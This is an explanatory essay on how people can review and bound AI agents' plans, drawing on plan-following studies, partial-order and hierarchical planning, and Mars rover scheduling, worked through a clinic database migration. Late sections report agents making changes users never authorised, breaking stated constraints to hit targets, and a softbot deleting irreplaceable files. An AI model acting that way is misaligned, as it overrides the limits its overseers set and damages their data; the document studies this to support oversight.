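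An agent can be unlikely to follow a whole plan and still likely to follow most of it. At *q* = 0.92, an agent carries out every step of a thirty-step plan as written only 8 percent of the time, but if its departures are isolated, it carries out more than 27 steps as written on average. Suppose the clinic's manager cares mainly about step 29, the deletion of the backup. The agent will carry out that step as written 92 percent of the time if departures are isolated, but only about 9 percent of the time (0.92²⁹) if the first departure throws off everything after it. The percentage of plans followed in full is the same in both cases, so the manager can't use it to tell which one applies.

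Oota and colleagues also counted completed steps in the runs with enforced plans. When DeepSeek-V4 divided household chores into subgoals, its plans averaged 13 steps. It completed 81 percent of the steps and 37 percent of the plans. If the steps had been independent, it would have completed about 7 percent of the plans, so the missed steps must have been concentrated in some of the runs. With fixed plans on Mind2Web, the same model completed 56 percent of the steps and 9 percent of the plans, close to the 7 percent expected if the steps were independent. Assuming independence therefore gives a rough estimate, which for long plans can be far below the actual share completed.

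### Are later steps less reliable?

To find out whether agents follow later steps less often than earlier ones, researchers would take plans of equal length and measure, for each step, the share of runs reaching it in which the agent did it as written. If that share fell between, say, step 2 and step 20, that would be a reason to leave later steps coarse, at least if missing information or a changing world caused the fall. If it stayed level, the end of a plan would deserve as much trust as the beginning. Neither the study by Oota and colleagues nor the other study of plan-following described below breaks down its results by step.

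The closest data come from an artificial task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, and the dictionary, which stayed the same throughout, supplied all the knowledge the model needed. Every error was therefore a failure to carry out a correct plan.

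All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. These models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by itself, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the task went on, so later steps were less reliable in this setting.

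The models may have become less accurate over time because they had more text to keep track of, or because their own mistakes led them to make more. The researchers tested this by replacing a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then checking its accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse than at the start even with a fully correct history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose.

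By contrast, the versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their history was right or wrong. In a further test, the researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly in one turn at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

Adding numbers is much simpler than moving a database, and Sinha and colleagues note that succeeding at addition is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real tasks. They also examined failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks. In roughly 20 to 48 percent of these failures, depending on the benchmark, agents kept repeating or building on their own errors. This pattern may help explain why missed steps were concentrated in some of Oota and colleagues' runs.

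Small improvements in reliability make a large difference to how long a plan can hold. Using the same formula, Sinha and colleagues calculate the length at which the chance of completing a task without error falls to one half:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *q*.

This gives about 8 steps at *q* = 0.92, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Better models could therefore quickly make the percentages in Oota and colleagues' table out of date. But the formula covers only the agent's own errors. Even a more reliable agent will have to depart from step 13 if it finds a third appointment status, and that may be the right thing to do.

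### Plans that someone else wrote

The agents in Oota and colleagues' experiments wrote their own plans, but *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received a plan in their standing instructions. It analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: read the code to find the bug, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code, and validate the patch. These coarse steps were the same for every bug, so the plan resembles an organisation's standard procedure more than a plan a reviewer approved for one job.

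The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations on the standard plan. Two variations left out a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added a task (running the project's existing tests or summarising the changes). One moved the patch before the reproduction, and one repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps.

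Their compliance score combines three fractions:

- Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Staying within the plan is the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or unplanned. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan did not include.

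The score is the cube root of their product. In one run, the agent wrote a reproduction test before it had read the code, then patched and validated. All four phases appeared, three of them in the right order, and there was no unplanned work, so the score is

(1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91.

This measure is lenient from a reviewer's point of view. In another run, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without testing it. It skipped half the plan, but the formula still gives 0.63. An agent that carried out the four-line clinic plan but skipped the backup would score 0.83.

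Devstral-small averaged about 0.9, DeepSeek-V3 about 0.8 and GPT-5 mini about 0.75 when the plan ended with a summary. Including the summary barely changed these three models' scores. But a high score doesn't prove that the agent was following the plan. Even without a plan, Devstral-small went through most of the standard sequence, presumably because it had learned it in training. When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often still reproduced the bug first.

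GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test, especially on easy bugs whose reports already contained enough information to find the fault. This looks sensible, since a general plan could not have taken that information into account. Devstral-small's reordering looks more like disregard for the plan, although the new order may have been better. The researchers speculate that likely causes include training, the strain a growing history puts on the agent's attention, and memorised solutions to a well-known benchmark.

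The reminders test one of these explanations. Repeating the standard plan every five steps gave the agent no new information about the bug, so it could not help with problems the plan had not covered. Yet DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, and all four models fixed more bugs. At least some deviations therefore seem to happen because an agent loses track of its plan, and repeating the plan is an easier remedy than shortening it. The other three models' compliance scores changed little, so the reminders may also have helped in some other way.

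On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the models were less likely to have seen in training, compliance was 13 percent lower on average. In many runs, the agents alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. This comparison used only 31 bugs, which the researchers chose because at least one model had fixed them with the standard plan.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that a bad plan is worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini fixed far fewer bugs when the plan omitted validation, but DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst results, but they are hard to interpret because it also began to produce malformed commands in hundreds of runs.

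Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less consistently when the plan left out that phase than when they had no plan, apparently because they took the omission as an instruction. Leaving a check out of a plan can therefore make the agent less likely to do it, even though a reviewer who approves a short plan may assume that the agent will still do the obvious checks.

Following a good plan can also do harm if the agent carries out a step badly. Agents with no plan fixed some bugs that agents with the standard plan did not. In those cases, the agents with the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test, then kept changing their patches to pass it.

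### Holding an agent to its plan

If agents often depart from their plans, a program could enforce those plans. Oota and colleagues report large gains from enforced plans, but most of the gains came from particular styles of planning. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan as text | One fixed plan, enforced | Best enforced style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
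| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 (several plans) |
| SWE-bench | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 (subgoals) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 58.0 (several plans) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 (several plans) |

In the multiple-plan style, the agent wrote up to four candidate plans, ran each one from a fresh start, and kept the run that scored best against a set of criteria. Having several attempts explains only part of the gain. DeepSeek-V4 completed 53 percent of the household chores when it made three attempts without a plan and the same scoring method picked the best. The clinic could not use this style on its real database, because an agent can't delete the old copy, look at the result and start again. The clinic would need a test copy of the whole system.

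The enforced fixed plan is the most relevant to a reviewer, because the agent has to carry out the steps the reviewer read. Gemma-4 improved greatly with it on three of the four benchmarks, going from 15 to 52 percent on the household chores. DeepSeek-V4 gained much less there, and on WebArena it completed 37 percent of tasks with a fixed plan, compared with 47 percent when it could depart from the plan. An agent that must keep to its original steps can't adjust when a website has an unexpected menu or an extra form.

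## Which choices can a plan leave open and still be checked?

A fixed list of steps usually settles more than it needs to, which is one problem with holding an agent to it. Planning researchers have long tried to avoid this through least commitment, which means leaving a choice open until something forces it. According to Minton, Bresina and Drummond's *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, Sacerdoti applied this principle to the order of steps in 1975. Later planners also recorded why each remaining ordering was necessary, and a reviewer can check those reasons.

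### What a partial-order plan records

A least-commitment planner needs a description of every action it can use, listing the action's preconditions (the facts that must be true before it can run) and its effects (the facts it makes true or false). The table describes six steps for the clinic's weekend. It includes a clean-up because this agent, like the one that wrote the thirty-step plan, treats deleting the backup as part of the job.

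| Step | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up | Old database exists | Backup exists | |
| Copy records | Old database exists | Records are in new database | |
| Notify staff | None | Staff know about the switch | |
| Switch website | Records are in new database; staff know about the switch | Website uses new database | |
| Delete old database | Backup exists; website uses new database | Old database has been deleted | Old database exists |
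| Clean up | Backup exists | Backup has been deleted | Backup exists |

Besides the steps themselves, the plan holds three kinds of information:

- Ordering constraints put one step before another, such as copying the records before switching the website. Two steps with no constraint between them can go in either order.
- Variable bindings settle or restrict which object a step uses. The switch might need "an account that can edit the website's settings", and the planner can choose the account later.
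- Causal links record which step supplies a fact that a later step needs. One link runs from the back-up step to the deletion, for the fact that a backup exists.

A causal link works only if the fact stays true until the later step runs. A step threatens the link if it would make the fact false and the ordering constraints allow it to run between the two linked steps. The clean-up threatens the link from the back-up step to the deletion, because it could remove the backup while the clinic still needs it. The planner can remove a threat by putting the threatening step before the step that supplies the fact (demotion) or after the step that needs it (promotion).

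### Building the clinic's plan

The standard algorithm works backwards from the goals. It begins with two dummy steps. The effects of "start" are the facts that hold on Friday evening, such as that the old database exists. The preconditions of "end" are the goals: the website uses the new database, and the agent has deleted both the old database and the backup. The algorithm then repeats five operations:

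1. If every precondition in the plan has a causal link, stop and return the plan.
2. Otherwise, pick a precondition that has no link.
3. Choose a step that makes it true, either one already in the plan or a new one. Add the causal link, and put the supplying step before the step that needs the fact.
4. If the step is new, add its preconditions to the list of those that need links.
5. Check every link for threats, and remove each threat by demotion or promotion. If neither is possible, go back and try a different choice.

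Suppose the algorithm first picks the goal "the old database has been deleted". It adds the deletion step, which has two preconditions. The first is that a backup exists, so the algorithm adds the back-up step and orders it before the deletion. The back-up step requires the old database to exist, which "start" establishes.

To meet the deletion's other precondition, the algorithm adds the website switch, which also achieves one of the goals. The records must be in the new database and the staff must know about the switch before it happens, so the algorithm adds the copying and notification steps before it. The plan so far doesn't order those two steps relative to each other or to the backup, so the agent can notify the staff at any time before the switch, even before the backup.

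The last goal is that the agent has removed the backup. The algorithm adds a clean-up step, which needs a backup to exist, and links it to the back-up step already in the plan. This creates a threat, because the clean-up could run before the deletion. Demotion would put the clean-up before the back-up step, when there is no backup to remove, so the algorithm uses promotion and puts the clean-up after the deletion. Every precondition now has a link, and the plan is finished.

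Some threats can be resolved by running the threatening step either earlier or later. Suppose the clean-up instead emptied the whole `/backup` folder to remove exports from earlier years. It would no longer require the new backup to exist, so the agent could run it before making the backup or after deleting the old database. Both orders pass the check, but the clinic will have a backup on Monday only if the agent empties the folder first. The planner could produce either order unless someone specifies that the clinic wants to keep the backup.

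### Why an open plan is not a vague one

The finished plan allows its steps to run in eight different orders. The deletion and the clean-up always come last. The copying and the notification can go in either order, but both must come before the switch. The backup can take any of four positions among those three steps, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 orders.

All eight orders work. In any order the plan allows, each step comes after the steps that supply its preconditions, and no step in between can undo those preconditions, because the algorithm has removed every threat. Each step can therefore run. This includes "end", whose preconditions are the goals, so every order achieves the goals.

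A reviewer can use this argument without listing the orders. The clinic's plan has ten causal links, and in three cases a step could undo a linked fact if it ran too early. The clean-up could remove the backup before the deletion, and the deletion could remove the old database before the backup or the copying. Checking the links and these three cases takes about as long as reading a few of the eight orders. The saving grows quickly when a plan allows more orders. Six steps that don't depend on one another have 6! = 720 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million, but a reviewer only has to confirm that each step has what it needs and that none undoes a fact another relies on.

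An open plan leaves a choice to the agent but states the limits of that choice. "Notify the staff before the switch" leaves the time open, and every permitted time is acceptable. "Clean up when finished" is vague because it doesn't state what the agent will remove or what has to be finished first, so a reviewer can't tell whether it puts the backup at risk. A few more words about what the clean-up deletes would make the plan checkable, and it wouldn't need to set a time.

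Leaving open which object a step acts on needs more care than leaving open the order of steps. A step that deletes "an old export" threatens the backup only if the agent picks this weekend's export. The algorithm can leave that choice open while it plans, but in its basic form it returns a plan only once every variable has a definite value, because an open one could conceal a threat. A reviewer could reasonably accept an open choice where any permitted value would do. The clinic may not care which authorised account switches the website, but it should insist that the plan exclude this weekend's export from deletion.

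Two steps that can run in either order may still need to run at separate times. Bäckström (1994), in *Finding Least Constrained Plans and Optimal Parallel Executions*, requires a plan to state whether steps can run at the same time, in addition to its ordering constraints. The clinic might let the agent make the backup before or after copying the records, but not want both jobs reading the old database at once.

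### What the check takes for granted

The guarantee assumes a simplified world in which the planner knows everything relevant about the starting situation, each action always has its listed effects, actions happen one at a time, and only the agent's actions change anything. A receptionist who books patients from home violates the last assumption. The reminder program that nobody told the agent about violates the first, because deleting the old database has an effect missing from that action's description.

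The check also depends on how well the descriptions are written. The table above uses the word "records" both for what the agent copies and for what the website needs, which hides the mistake in step 13 of the thirty-step plan. With more exact wording, the copying step's effect would be that the booked and attended appointments are in the new database, while the switch's precondition would be that all appointments are there. No step achieves that precondition, so it would have no causal link and the algorithm could not finish. Precise effects can therefore expose a mistake that a longer list of actions might not, as long as the agent describes its own actions accurately.

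The check also can't find a goal that someone forgot to state. The thirty-step plan deletes the old database in step 28 and the backup in step 29, which is the order that promotion produces. If the clinic had listed "a backup exists" among its goals, the plan would have had a link from the back-up step to "end", and the clean-up step, which deletes the backup, would have threatened that link. The clean-up can't run before the backup is made or after the plan ends, so the algorithm would have had to leave it out. If the agent had still listed deleting the backup as a goal, the algorithm would have found no plan, which would at least have alerted someone to the disagreement before the weekend.

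None of the reviewer experiments described earlier used plans with causal links. Reviewers might find ten links as tedious to check as thirty steps, or trust the links because they look rigorous.

### Is it always better to wait?

Planning researchers originally valued least commitment because they expected it to save computing time. A planner that fixes the order of two steps too early may have to undo that decision and everything that depends on it. Minton and colleagues tested this expectation by comparing two planners that differed only in how they ordered a new step. One ordered it relative to every step already in the plan, and the other only relative to steps it interacted with, such as a step whose precondition it would undo.

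They proved that the second planner never has more possible plans to search than the first, and sometimes has exponentially fewer, because one partial-order plan can represent many sequences. It spends longer on each plan, but the extra time is small by comparison. Still, it isn't always faster. In one set of problems, it was faster when both planners followed each line of choices to its end before backing up, but not when they sampled lines of choices at random.

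Veloso and Stone, in *FLECS*, went further and argued that no single strategy suits every problem. They built a planner that can switch between delaying decisions about order and making them early, and illustrated the need for it with painting jobs:

- With one brush that never comes fully clean, the painter must use light colours before dark ones. It pays to decide on all the colours first and put them in order afterwards. Planning time grew roughly in line with the number of goals when the planner waited, and exponentially when it committed early.
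- With several brushes that are each good for one colour only, early commitment works better. The planner keeps track of which brushes it has used, so it doesn't assign the same one twice.
- With a few rollers for many walls, the best approach is to wait until the planner has grouped the walls by colour, then commit to that group before planning the next.

Committing early helps because the planner then knows what the situation will be at that point and can choose the next action to suit it. Researchers have also built planners that postpone other decisions, such as which action to use or how to remove a threat. Postponing these decisions can save time too, but postponing every decision can be inefficient.

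An agent can write an ordinary numbered list, and a program can then turn it into a partial-order plan for the reviewer by removing the orderings that don't matter. Bäckström showed that if a computer can quickly test whether a plan is valid, it can also quickly remove unnecessary orderings one at a time until it can remove no more. The result may still have more orderings than another version of the same plan. Bäckström also showed that finding the version with the fewest is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The problem is hard when several steps supply overlapping sets of facts that a later step needs, because the program must then find the smallest group of steps that supplies them all.

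These results are about how much work a computer does to find or simplify a plan. They don't show how much ordering a person needs to understand one. A reviewer doesn't particularly need the version with the fewest orderings, since it is enough to know which ones are necessary.

### Defending a flexible plan at a meeting

NASA's Mars rover teams have had to review flexible plans under time pressure. For the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in January 2004, an operator on Earth assembled each day's plan with a program called MAPGEN and presented it at an approval meeting. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan there before it was turned into commands. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, who helped to build the system, describe what worked and what did not, based on their observations rather than an experiment.

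MAPGEN's internal plan let start times vary within limits, but the program displayed only one schedule at a time. It showed the allowed schedule closest to the one the operator had seen before the latest change. The operator could drag an activity to a new time, and the program would keep it within its permitted range and move other activities to fit.

The program could also plan a whole day by itself. These plans contained nearly as many scientific observations as possible, but they lacked an intuitive structure, and operators found them hard to explain at the approval meeting. Operators rarely used the feature and instead added a few observations at a time, which let them understand the plan as it grew.

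When an activity would not fit, MAPGEN could show a minimal set of conflicting constraints. Operators found this useful when editing constraints, but when they were building a plan, the set could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it. Bresina and colleagues found that they could typically shorten these explanations by a factor of ten, which would still leave dozens of items in the worst cases.

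Part of the problem was that the sets mixed two kinds of constraint. Some expressed what the scientists wanted, such as a gap of at least thirty minutes between two measurements. Others existed only because two activities could not overlap and the program had to pick an order for them. Bresina and colleagues call these orderings "hidden", since an operator would have no reason to know about them. A numbered list from an AI agent has the same defect, because the numbering doesn't show whether an order is essential or arbitrary.

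### A rover that sets its own schedule

The 2004 rovers received fixed sequences of commands, so their plans were no longer flexible by the time the rovers carried them out. The Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, worked similarly at first. A plan with fixed times must allow plenty of extra time in case an activity runs long. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on the earlier Curiosity rover took an average of 28 percent less time than predicted.

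In October 2023, the Perseverance rover began to set its own schedule within limits that people on Earth specify. Its onboard planner can start an activity early when the previous one finishes ahead of time, delay it when the equipment is still too cold, and reschedule the rest of the day after a larger change (Parjan and Gaines, 2024, *In OBP We Trust*). In an example from *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025), the old system started a set of remote observations at 11:54:30 and a drive at 13:12:34. The new system gives the observations a window from 11:30 to 13:30 and an expected duration of 53 minutes, and requires the drive to start after them.

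Operators can look at one example schedule instead of imagining every schedule these rules allow. A program on Earth produces the example using the same basic method as the rover, and a simulator then runs it through a copy of the rover's software. If an activity doesn't fit, a tool called Crosscheck shows which of its constraints conflict and what the operators could change. Agrawal and colleagues write that with realistic plans, the conflict never involved more than three constraints. That is far easier to read than MAPGEN's hundreds, but the counts are not directly comparable because Crosscheck combines constraints of the same type before counting them.

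In weekly test sessions, operators could usually work out what to change from Crosscheck's short notes alone, but the scheduling vocabulary confused them. The tool displayed "valid intervals" (the stretches of time in which an activity would satisfy a given constraint), which were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background. To understand everything on the screen, operators also had to know how the scheduler worked, for example that it places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed.

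The team also considered showing operators many ways a day could go. Ramaswamy, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting Automation in Spacecraft Activity Planning with Simulation and Visualization*, presented a tool to give people an intuition about the scheduler. It ran the same plan many times and showed how often each activity failed and whether activities changed order. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, report that the original idea was to simulate a "multiverse" of outcomes before approving a plan, but for daily use the team now simulates only the most likely one and deals with problems as they arise. They consider this sufficient because time windows, dependencies and other limits leave little room for surprises, even when activities switch order. The team also rules out plans that could lead to substantially different days, such as one in which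 the rover might either drive or drill.

Some of the rover's behaviour still surprised experienced operators. They expected it to choose start times that saved energy, but about nine times out of ten it started an activity as early as they had allowed. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend teaching operators to expect this and giving them a tool that narrows the time windows to save energy. Heating was harder to understand because engineers had added workarounds that reduced the rover's safety margins without showing this to operators, so the rover's behaviour sometimes seemed physically impossible. In both cases, operators could see which choices were permitted but could not tell how the rover would choose among them.

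The mission introduced this freedom in stages. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) reports that the rover could at first change only the timing of activities, not their order. Connell and colleagues explain that the ground software fixed the order by adding extra constraints to every plan, partly to build trust. The mission later allowed reordering, along with optional activities that the rover carries out if it has time and energy to spare. More than 150 staff took a training course with over ten hours of material, and for about six months each planning shift had a specialist in the new system.

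By the end of January 2025, the mission had used 257 of these plans, covering 429 Martian days. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system. Six involved activity failures, and none made the mission return to fixed sequences. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports a total of more than 400 plans and 700 days by December 2025. People can evidently approve flexible plans day after day for important work. But these people were trained specialists, several hours into a shift devoted to planning, and their software enforced every constraint. Someone approving an agent's plan between other tasks has none of those advantages.

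The flexible plans were also poor records of what the rover had done. The approved plan was accurate enough under the old system, but under the new one the actual schedule can differ so much that the team built a program to produce a second copy of each plan, with the times corrected from the rover's data. A clinic that lets its agent choose when to notify staff would likewise need a log to show when it did.

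Both rover missions displayed one concrete schedule instead of an abstract set of constraints, and the clinic's agent could do the same. It could list the six steps in the order it expects to follow and add a note wherever the order matters, such as "Delete the old database only after the website has switched and while the backup still exists." Next to the notification, it could write "any time before the switch". The reviewer would still read a short list, but would know which changes to the order could cause problems.

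## When can a reviewer rely on a step whose details are missing?

A coarse step doesn't specify the actions it involves, unlike a partial-order plan, which lists every step but leaves the order open. A reviewer who approves "Copy the appointment records into the new database" doesn't know what program the agent will run or how it will handle a record that doesn't fit. They can still have good reasons to rely on the step, depending on what they know about the ways the agent could carry it out.

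### From coarse steps to actions

In hierarchical planning, the planner starts with a few coarse steps and replaces each with more specific ones, which researchers call refinement. It continues until only primitive steps remain, which the agent can carry out directly, such as running one command. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes a common version, the hierarchical task network, in which people write the permitted refinements in advance. An agent based on a language model usually has no prewritten refinements and makes them up as it works.

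Long plans need coarse steps. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key. Nobody could plan that far ahead without larger steps, such as giving a conference talk.

One coarse plan therefore covers many detailed ones. If each line of the clinic's four-line plan had five possible refinements, approving it would permit 5⁴ = 625 detailed plans. Some might not work, and others might work in ways the clinic would find unacceptable.

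### Can the agent always fill in the details?

A reviewer might hope that the agent can find a way to carry out any coarse plan that makes sense. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines this formally. A planning problem with coarse and detailed levels has the property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can refine every coarse solution into a detailed one without changing the coarse plan.

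Whether every coarse plan can be refined into a detailed one depends on what the coarse level leaves out. One standard method makes a coarse version of a problem by dropping some preconditions. Suppose the clinic's new database accepts records only once the booking website is connected to it. If the coarse level drops that precondition, a plan to copy the records and then switch the website looks fine, but the agent can't refine it, although the opposite order would work.

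The words "whenever any detailed solution exists" also limit the property to tasks that are possible. If nobody at the clinic has the password for the website's settings, no plan can switch the website, but the property can still hold.

Bacchus and Yang point out in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that problems often lack the property. They model this with a probability *p* that the planner can refine a coarse plan to the next level, so the property corresponds to *p* = 1. If each plan has *B* candidate refinements, a planner wastes the most work when *p* is between 1/*B* and 1. With *B* = 5 and *p* = 0.6, each refinable plan leads on average to three more that are refinable at the next level, so a line that eventually fails can keep growing for several levels before the planner discovers the failure. With the same *B* and *p* below 0.2, bad lines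 end quickly.

In their model, planners typically waste less work when refinement becomes more likely to succeed as the plan gets more detailed, because they are less likely to fail near the end. This suggests that a coarse plan should include the details most likely to make it fail. The clinic's four-line plan should cover how the new database accepts records and leave out the name of the export file.

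Failing late is a bigger problem for an agent than for a planner. A planner can discard a sequence of steps that fails and try another, but an agent that fills in each step only when it gets there may already have acted on the earlier ones. Suppose it stores the backup on the new server and leaves too little room for the appointments. The coarse plan would have worked if the agent had stored the backup elsewhere. The agent can still move the file, but if it had already deleted the old database, it could not undo that.

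An agent that works this way needs a stronger guarantee. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) provides one for what it calls a sound abstraction, in which, roughly, every detailed way of carrying out a coarse action has the results given in the coarse description. The agent can then refine the actions one at a time, in any permitted way, and the whole plan will still reach its goal. For the clinic's plan to have this guarantee, the description of the backup step would have to mention disk space.

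### What a coarse step can reach

Most coarse steps have no such guarantee, but a reviewer can still ask what they might lead to. In 2007, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed that planners describe a coarse step by the set of states the agent could reach by some refinement of it. They called this an "angelic" semantics because it assumes the agent will choose among the refinements in its own best interest.

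Lascarides, in *Planning and acting in the real world*, writes Reach(*s*, *h*) for the states that the agent can reach from state *s* by some refinement of step *h*. For two steps in a row, the planner collects what the second can reach from every state the first can reach:

Reach(*s*, [*h*₁, *h*₂]) = ⋃ Reach(*s*′, *h*₂), for all *s*′ in Reach(*s*, *h*₁).

A coarse plan can achieve a goal if at least one of the states it can reach satisfies the goal. If planners count only such plans as solutions, every coarse solution can be refined into a detailed plan that achieves the goal. This is called the downward refinement property.

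Working out the exact set can be as hard as writing the detailed plan, so planners use two approximations. The pessimistic set, Reach⁻, contains only states the agent can definitely reach, and may miss some. The optimistic set, Reach⁺, contains every state it can reach, and may include some it can't. The true set lies between them:

Reach⁻ ⊆ Reach ⊆ Reach⁺.

Lascarides illustrates the optimistic set with a trip to the airport. Taking a taxi uses up the traveller's cash, while driving leaves their car in the airport car park. A simple description that lists both as possible effects would allow a state where the cash is gone and the car is at the airport, even though neither way of travelling produces both.

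Now suppose the clinic's plan includes the coarse step "convert the records", which puts them into the new database's format. The agent's conversion program works on 19,600 of the 20,000 records, including every upcoming appointment. The other 400 are old records in which someone typed the date as free text, such as "Tues after Easter". The agent may be able to recover some of these dates from billing records, but nobody has checked.

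The pessimistic set has one state, in which the agent has converted the 19,600. The optimistic set also includes the states in which it has converted some or all of the other 400 as well. The table shows what this means for three possible goals.

| Goal | In the pessimistic set? | In the optimistic set? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert all upcoming appointments | Yes | Yes | The step can achieve it |
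| Convert all 20,000 records | No | Yes | Nobody knows yet |
| Also restore records lost in last year's disk failure | No | No | The step will fail |

The reviewer needs the details to know that the step can work for the second goal, but not for the first. The agent should refine the step at least far enough to find out whether the billing records contain the 400 dates, which it could do on Friday without changing anything. Adding detail only where a step is uncertain is a more useful rule than adding it everywhere.

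Even the pessimistic set guarantees only that a suitable refinement exists, and the agent still has to choose it. A reviewer who doesn't want to depend on that choice can instead check whether every state in the optimistic set is acceptable. In this example, every state has all the upcoming appointments converted, so the clinic can open on Monday whatever the agent decides about the old records. But this check is reliable only if the optimistic set includes every state the agent might produce. If the program could shift every appointment by an hour, the set would have to include the state with the shifted appointments, and the step would fail the check.

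### Limits on the way to the result

An agent can reach the same goal by acceptable or unacceptable methods. It could convert the records in a working copy. It could also convert them inside `clinic_old` before copying them across, which would destroy the originals, or upload them to a free conversion website, which would expose patients' data. All three methods might leave the same appointments in `clinic_new`.

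Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, described this problem for what they called softbots, or software robots. In one of their examples, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of limit:

- A "dont-disturb" limit names a condition that no action may make false at any time. It takes priority over the user's goal, so the agent must refuse a task that it can't do without breaking the limit.
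- A "restore" limit allows the agent to make a condition false temporarily if it puts things right by the end. The user's goal takes priority over it.

Neither requires the agent to fix what was already wrong when it started. If some rows in `clinic_old` are already damaged on Friday, leaving them that way doesn't break a rule against damaging rows.

Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each action against the dont-disturb limits before adding it to the plan, much as a partial-order planner checks for threats to causal links. If deleting a file would break a limit, the planner can archive the file first or look for another way to free the space. The planner assumes the same simplified world as partial-order planning, and Weld and Etzioni leave open how to remove that assumption.

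Current agents sometimes make changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 leading language models on 201 tasks and compared every change they made with a list of what the user had authorised. The agents went beyond the list in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the goal. These tasks contain deliberate traps, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested two kinds of agent on business software, and they made changes in 11 of 931 attempts when the task was only to provide information. An agent probably has more opportunities to change too much when it is asked to change something.

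A reviewer could approve "convert the records" with these conditions attached:

- *Result:* every appointment in `clinic_old`, whatever its status, appears exactly once in `clinic_new`. Start times are in universal time, except where the agent can't establish the date.
- *Acceptance check:* the totals match for each status, and a receptionist finds 30 randomly chosen appointments at the right time in the paper diary.
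- Write only to `clinic_new` and to one temporary folder.
- Never change or delete anything in `clinic_old` or `/backup`.
- Never send patient data outside the clinic's own servers.
- Never guess a date. Keep the original text and list the record for the manager.
- Before finishing, delete the temporary files that this step created, and no others.

The limits apply only during this step, because a later step deletes `clinic_old`. They are quicker to read than a list of commands, and they cover every way of doing the conversion, including ways the agent hasn't thought of yet. The last limit is a restore limit, and the others that restrict what the agent may do are dont-disturb limits. The restore limit's wording follows a distinction in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harm that coding agents cause while doing their tasks. In that benchmark, deleting temporary files that the task generated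 may be part of the request, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder exceeds it.

*VeriHarm-Bench* also suggests how to choose limits. One of its conditions for calling an effect unintended is that a careful, competent agent could complete the task without it. Losing the original records meets that condition, so the clinic gives up little by ruling it out. Using some disk space doesn't meet it, and a limit against that would make the step impossible.

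An agent may break a written limit. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for agents that understand a constraint but break it to meet a performance target. Software can enforce some limits, for example by giving the agent an account that can only read `clinic_old`.

### When to stop adding detail

Unlike the limits, the acceptance check lets the clinic judge the result without having approved the actions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses this method to score agents on 507 business tasks, such as handling a return or an insurance claim. It compares the final database with the correct one and looks for extra effects, such as duplicate records, but doesn't require a particular sequence of steps. The checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* looked only for the requested result, so an agent that also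 created a second record still passed. The clinic guards against this by requiring that each appointment appear "exactly once".

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes dividing work according to whether the results can be checked. Under its rule, "contract-first decomposition", a person or agent hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they split the task and apply the same rule to each part. They stop when an available check can verify each part, which may happen long before anyone has named the individual actions.

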